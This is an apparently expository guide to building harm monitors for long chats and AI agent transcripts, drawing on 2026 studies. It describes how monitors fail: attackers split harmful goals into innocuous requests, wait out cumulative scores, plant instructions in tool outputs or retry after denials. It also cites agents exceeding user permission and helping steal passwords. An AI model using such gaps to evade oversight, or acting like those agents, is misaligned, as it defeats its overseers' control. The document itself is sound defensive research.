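For a short harmful passage that could appear anywhere, the best starting point is the maximum of rolling means, which is the highest average score in any window of the conversation. The window should be no longer than the shortest passage the developer wants to catch, because a longer one dilutes that passage's score with the scores of harmless text around it. If the classifier can only score whole chunks, the equivalent is to flag the conversation when any chunk scores above a threshold that accounts for the number of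 chunks.

Evidence from another task supports using a maximum on longer texts. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) uses probes to find statements that a language model has made up in long answers. On one model, the maximum beat the mean by 8.1 AUC points when answers were limited to 256 tokens and by 12.1 when they were limited to 1,024. On two other models, the lead was only one to five points, and on one of them it did not grow with length.

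Averaging scores can be the better choice when the verdict depends on the whole text. McKenzie and colleagues found that the mean and two kinds of weighted mean generally outperformed both the maximum and the maximum of rolling means. They suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it. The two maximum rules did nearly as well as the averages on one set of medical dialogues, where particular words may have been enough to decide the verdict.

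On short texts, a developer can also score only the last token, whose activations reflect everything before it. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.952 for this rule on texts of at most 512 tokens, compared with 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. McKenzie and colleagues, however, found that scoring the last token performed consistently poorly. The two results come from different tasks and probes, so a developer should test the rule before adopting it.

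Harm that builds up over several turns needs a rule whose score rises with repetition. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, points out that no weighted average does this. If every turn scores 0.5, the average is 0.5 after one turn and after twenty, and a threshold of 0.7 is never reached. A maximum has the same limitation. Corll's alternative starts with the highest turn score and adds to it:

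score = highest turn score + 0.45 × share of suspicious turns + bonuses.

The rule adds bonuses for more than one kind of suspicious phrase, for rising scores and for repeated requests. Four turns that each score 0.5 for the same kind of phrase now reach a combined score of 0.95. The rule caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations.

Those results somewhat overstate how well the rule works. Corll assembled nearly all the attacks from suspicious sentences, several to a conversation, and that pattern raises the formula's score. The formula also uses the share of suspicious turns rather than their number, so harmless turns again dilute the score in long conversations. Four suspicious turns out of 40 add only 0.045, giving a score of about 0.55, and the attack goes undetected.

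A cumulative sum, a method from industrial quality control that Corll cites as an inspiration, avoids this:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k).

Each turn adds its score minus an allowance k, and the total never falls below zero. With k at 0.2, four consecutive turns that score 0.5 bring the total to 1.2, no matter how many harmless turns came before. An attacker can still wait for the total to fall between suspicious requests. A smaller k makes it fall more slowly but causes more false alarms. Corll does not test this version on conversations.

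Neither formula works if every turn looks innocent. Corll's rule caught none of the attacks in a collection where they escalate gradually in harmless wording, because its search for suspicious phrases found no matches. The questions about the gym's closing time and exits also look innocent one at a time, so catching them requires a classifier that reads the turns together, such as the detectors that carry a state from one turn to the next.

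### Setting thresholds at the lengths in use

All these rules produce scores whose range changes with length, so a threshold that works on single prompts may fail on conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) gives an extreme case. One detector, using a threshold its developers had chosen on one safety dataset, flagged all 120 harmless chats in a sample of ordinary multi-turn conversations. Two other detectors, with thresholds from a different benchmark, flagged between 0% and 20% of about 1,000 such chats.

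A threshold that raises no false alarms on the calibration data may still raise them on new inputs. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tests a guardrail based on text similarity. The chosen threshold raised no alarms on 192 harmless calibration items for either of two models, but on new request templates and source formats it flagged 8% of one model's harmless replies and 36% of the other's. Zero alarms in 192 items is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%, so chance does not explain the increase, and the change in the inputs must have caused it.

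Chunk size also needs care. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tests detectors of planted instructions on passages of ordinary contract text, cut to different lengths. Some detectors flagged almost everything once passages reached 16 to 24 tokens. One flagged 64-token passages more often than 96-token passages, by 37 percentage points. Most hardly ever flagged anything at any length. Splitting a document often leaves a short piece at the end, and if the detector is sensitive to length, that piece alone could cause the whole document to be flagged. Starting the last chunk earlier, so that it is full length and overlaps the previous one, avoids the problem.

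If a monitor checks a conversation after every turn, the developer should calibrate it on whole conversations. A false-positive rate of 0.1% per check becomes 4.9% per conversation over 50 checks if the errors are independent. The simplest method is to run the complete system on real harmless conversations, record the highest score each one reaches, and set the threshold so that only an acceptable share of them exceeds it. This accounts for the dependence between turns without having to model it.

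The developer should set the threshold separately for several bands of length, for example up to 1,000 tokens, 1,000 to 10,000, and longer. Each band needs enough data, because at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only three of 3,000 harmless conversations score above the threshold, which still gives a rough estimate. If long conversations are scarce, a cautious choice is to use a looser target for them and send flagged cases to a second stage instead of blocking them.

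Length bands with equal false-positive rates can still differ in the share of unsafe conversations the classifier catches. With the thresholds fixed, the developer should measure unsafe recall in every band, as in the earlier tests of length, and include attacks that unfold over many turns. An attacker can choose the length of a conversation, so the lowest recall in any band matters more than the average. If recall drops sharply in that band even at a high false-positive rate, the developer should change the aggregation rule or train on longer examples.

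## Choosing what a monitor of AI agents reads

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a software tool, such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result and chooses its next step. A monitor is a harm classifier that reads the record of this work, called a transcript. The transcripts in *ATBench* (2026), a test set for such monitors, contain the user's instructions, the agent's own text, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. Each of these parts can make a monitor more or less accurate.

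| Part | Writer | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's instructions | The user | What the agent has permission to do | A harmful goal may arrive in harmless-looking pieces |
| Agent's own text | The agent | Why the agent takes a step | It may justify a step that nobody approved |
| Tool calls | The agent | What the agent does | A command's effect may depend on files or settings elsewhere |
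| Tool outputs | Websites, files, programs, other people | What happened, and where a value came from | Long logs bury the evidence, and outsiders can plant instructions |

Agent transcripts can be very long. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140, averaging 156 steps and 182,000 characters, or very roughly 45,000 tokens. Much of a typical transcript is ordinary code and logs, so a harmful action is easily diluted. The format is also a problem for guards trained on chats. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models as guards on records of tool calls. Their scores correlated at about 0.8 with their scores on a test of structured data, but at only 0.05 with their resistance to jailbreaks.

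### Judging an action, a turn or a session

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a session in which an agent helps steal passwords. The agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, and mails them to the attacker at message 68. At message 14, a monitor might reasonably classify the draft as part of a security exercise, but if it waits for the session to finish, the passwords have already been stolen.

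Checking each tool call before it runs can prevent harm, which matters most for irreversible actions. But it misses harm that arises only from a sequence of calls, and every extra check is another chance of a false alarm.

A single step may reveal little about whether an agent's task is harmful. The harmful tasks in *AgentHazard* (2026) consist of steps that look ordinary one at a time. No guard flagged more than 5% of the tasks after reading the first step, and the best flagged 27% after reading every step. These guards read only the task descriptions, not what the agent did. The detection rates also don't show whether longer inputs caused more false alarms.

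Judging a whole turn, meaning everything the agent does in response to one user message, puts related actions together and reduces the number of checks, but a destructive command may already have run by the time of the verdict. Judging the whole session can reveal slow escalation and harm by omission. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) points out that guards and their benchmarks mostly look for forbidden actions. If an agent closes a customer's account without sending a required warning, no single action is forbidden, and only a check of the longer record can find the missing warning. However, session verdicts come last and require the longest input.

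A guard that judges one of these units well may be worse at judging another. In *StepGuard* (2026), a guard called AgentDoG had a higher average F1 on whole transcripts than the general model its developers started from, but a lower one on single steps. Developers should therefore train and test a monitor on the unit it will judge. If an agent can cause irreversible harm, it makes sense to check risky actions before they run and review the session separately afterwards.

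### Which parts to show

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks actions that the user would otherwise have to approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The developers remove the agent's own text so that it can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. They remove tool outputs because outsiders can plant instructions there. A separate detector scans each tool output before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent.

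The developers also tried adding the agent's text and the tool outputs, which made the classifier worse at catching "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user allowed. Giving it only the tool calls led to the fewest misses, but it blocked things the user had plainly requested. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons, and the test set had only 52 overeager actions, so small differences could be due to chance.

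Removing tool outputs also removes evidence the classifier may need. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a query result or made it up. A similar problem arises when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives its instructions as if they came from a user, so everything in them looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the first agent delegates the task, while the original request is still visible, and again when the results come back.

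By contrast, Pramod and colleagues tested a monitor that reads everything. They used two kinds of attack. In the first, a user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen harmless-looking requests. In the second, the agent obeys an instruction planted in a tool output. The table shows results for one monitor, the language model Gemma 4, at a false-positive rate of at most 10%. A detection counts as "in time" if the first flag comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that completes the harm.

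| Monitor reads | Monitor judges | Split requests caught | Caught in time | Planted instructions caught | Caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current message | The action | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Full record | Overall intent of the tasks | 96% | 17% | – | – |
| Full record | The agent's current action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Passages quoted from the record | The quotations | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

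The first and third monitors both judge the agent's current action, so comparing them shows the effect of context. Adding the full record raised recall by 16 points on split requests and 18 on planted instructions. These are among the clearest gains from context in any of these experiments.

The second monitor reads the same record as the third but answers a different question. In the test with planted instructions, it did barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.52, and no threshold brought its false-positive rate below 63%. The harmless transcripts in this test contain the same planted text, but the agent ignores it, so the monitor probably reacted to the text whether or not the agent obeyed it. An operator may also want to know about planted text, but a separate detector like Anthropic's can report it separately from the agent's behaviour.

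Judging the action didn't remove every error of this kind. When the agent refused at the first harmful point, most of the ten monitor models still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts. The exact figures may differ for real agents, because a single model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools' outputs. The "in time" scores are also somewhat too high, since choosing the threshold on separate data lowered them by about 12 points on split requests.

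The two sets of results are compatible. In Anthropic's results, whether an action is overeager depends mainly on what the user permitted, which the user's messages show. A split request may become clear only from the agent's replies and the tools' results. Pramod and colleagues did not test a monitor that reads only user messages and tool calls, so it is unclear how much of their gain depended on the remaining text.

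A compromise is to withhold raw outputs from the monitor but give it selected facts from a trusted source. An otherwise routine code push can be a leak if the repository is public, so Anthropic's classifier now receives the repository's visibility. It also receives the repository's current state before a command that could discard work. Operators can list the repositories, storage and domains they trust, so that the classifier stops blocking routine internal work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), changes that mainly added such facts reduced the miss rate on attacks built by the testing company Apollo Research from 12% to 7%. The announcement doesn't give matching false-positive rates, so part of the improvement may have come from blocking more actions overall.

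### A recent window, a summary or the full record

Showing a monitor only the most recent steps keeps the input short, but it can leave out the instruction that permitted an action or the first half of a harmful sequence. In the *LongRCA Bench* transcripts, which all record failed tasks, the mistake that caused the failure came a median of 48 steps before the end, so a reviewer who read only the last 48 steps of each transcript would miss about half of these mistakes.

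A summary covers the whole session in less space, but it can omit the one line that mattered, and the model that writes it may repeat the agent's own account or follow a planted instruction. *TRACE* (2026), which compresses long transcripts for harm detection, lists "sparse causal cues" among the evidence of risk in them, and a summary can easily lose such cues. The full record omits nothing, but it takes the most compute to process and exposes the monitor to dilution.

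The most detailed evidence on transcript length comes from fault-finding, not harm detection. In these tests, a model reads the transcript of a failed task and must name the step where the decisive mistake occurred. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, found that the accuracy of existing methods fell from 35–50% on short transcripts to below 15% on long ones. Their own method stayed above 20%. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy in five length groups:

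| Steps in transcript | Transcripts | Full record in one prompt | Best existing method | *LongRCA Bench*'s method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–63 | 290 | 21.4% | 27.9% | 34.8% |
| 64–129 | 211 | 6.2% | 11.4% | 18.5% |
| 130–172 | 212 | 2.8% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| 173–220 | 215 | 0.9% | 7.9% | 18.6% |
| 221–728 | 212 | 1.9% | 6.1% | 23.6% |

Part of this decline comes from the task itself. A random guess at the step is right 1 time in 30 on a 30-step transcript and 1 time in 300 on a 300-step one, whereas a harm monitor always chooses between two answers. The task is also hard for people, since pairs of annotators agreed on the exact step only 40% of the time. The length groups also contain different kinds of work, but the mix of sources doesn't explain the whole decline. Within two of the five sources, every method did worse on the transcripts with the most text than on those with the least.

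Both new methods use summaries to shorten the record instead of simply truncating it. Qi and colleagues show their model the task instruction and the current step in full, a moderate summary of the two steps before it, and a brief outline of everything earlier. Replacing this scheme with plain truncation lowered average accuracy from 38.6% to 17.6%. That drop overstates the value of summaries, because a single prompt with the same truncation scored 30.1%. Truncation seems to have especially harmed the later stages of their method. Zhang and colleagues use summaries to find suspicious steps, then retrieve the original text of those steps for the final judgement. Their method did best in every length group, though its lead can't be attributed to any single component with statistical confidence.

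For harm detection itself, *TraceSafe* reports stable accuracy on transcripts of up to 22,000 characters, and higher accuracy at 15 or more steps than at five. The researchers suggest that in longer transcripts the agent's behaviour takes up more of the text relative to the fixed descriptions of its tools. This is only mild reassurance, because when the models had to answer "safe" or "unsafe", their average accuracy over the two classes was between 46% and 63%, so most had little accuracy to lose. The researchers also ended each harmful transcript at the step they had altered, so the harmful action usually came last, where it is easiest to find.

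These transcripts are also short. Twenty-two thousand characters is about an eighth of the average in *LongRCA Bench*, and *RePolicy* (2026) reports that the *ATBench* transcripts average only about 3,950 tokens. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) combines six labelled collections for harm detection, including these two, but each follows its own policy, so combining them wouldn't isolate the effect of length either.

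In an Anthropic study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a dangerous command. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of these commands, and its block rate stayed flat as sessions grew longer. Each command was obviously dangerous by itself, so the result provides little evidence about harm spread over many steps. Leaving out tool outputs may also have helped keep the rate flat, because the classifier's input then grows much more slowly than the transcript.

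Until someone compares these options on long harmful transcripts, the safest default is to give the monitor the user's instructions and the current action in full, summarise earlier actions, and let it retrieve the original text of any step it needs.

### When to call a slower check

Auto mode first applies fixed rules that allow edits inside the project folder and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. This avoids needless checks and false alarms, but it also lets through any harmful edit in that folder. Anthropic accepts this risk because users can review and reverse such edits. A fast classifier then gives a one-word verdict on each remaining action, and anything it flags goes to a slower check that reasons about the same input.

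| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast check, then slow check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slow check removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also cleared some dangerous actions that the fast check had caught. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, does not authorise overwriting the code's shared history. A classifier that reasons more can therefore still be misled by context that resembles consent.

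A blocked agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry, which makes a fairly sensitive monitor tolerable. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a denial. But retries also give a dangerous action more chances to pass. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. Auto mode limits retries by returning to manual approval after three denials in a row or 20 in a session.

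Sending a case to a person helps only if that person reads it carefully. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. In the study with paid testers, people stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The share they stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An operator should therefore send people few cases, each with the action, the relevant instruction and the evidence from the transcript.

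### Why most alerts are false

Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor has an unsafe recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In a million sessions, it flags 80 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The share of alerts that are real is

80 / (80 + 9,999) ≈ 0.8%.

If recall halves on long transcripts, the monitor flags 40 harmful sessions, and the share of alerts that are correct falls to 0.4%. Total alerts drop only from 10,079 to 10,039, so an operator who watches alert volume wouldn't notice that the monitor now misses 60 harmful sessions instead of 20.

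Reducing false alarms has a larger effect on the share of alerts that are real. At 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, that share is about 7%. To reach 50% at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, or one false alarm in 12,500 harmless sessions.

Published results fall far short of this. *BraveGuard* (2026) trains guards on records of agents operating computers, and they outperform guards without that training. On *ATBench*, one of them reached 95.2% recall, 86.4% accuracy and an F1 of 86.1%, which works out to a false-positive rate of about 21%. If one session in 10,000 were harmful, only about one alert in 2,200 would be real. Even at a 10% false-positive rate, the limit that Pramod and colleagues set, only about one alert in 1,000 would be real. Such monitors can still serve as the first stage of a cascade, but their alerts can't go straight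 to human reviewers.

### An acceptance test

Before the test, the operator should write down the expected rate of harm, the lowest acceptable recall and the number of alerts that reviewers can read in a day. The test then has five steps.

1. Run the complete monitor, with its threshold already fixed, on harmless sessions from the agent's real work. Include sessions in which the agent refused a harmful request or ignored a planted instruction. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 sessions without a single false alarm.
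2. Insert harmful actions into other real sessions, some as a single step and some spread over many. Vary their position, and cover every length that the agent reaches in use.
3. Pair each harmful session with one in which the user clearly authorised the same action. A monitor that flags both versions is reacting to the action alone, and one that passes both may be accepting weak evidence of consent.
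4. Count a detection only if it comes early enough to stop the harm. Report recall separately for each length and each kind of harm, and use the expected rate of harm to calculate what share of alerts would be real.
5. Repeat the test without the agent's own text, without the tool outputs and without the older steps. If removing a part lowers neither recall nor the share of real alerts at any length, leave it out.

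The monitor fails if its recall at any length is below the agreed minimum or if it produces more alerts than the reviewers can read, regardless of its average score.
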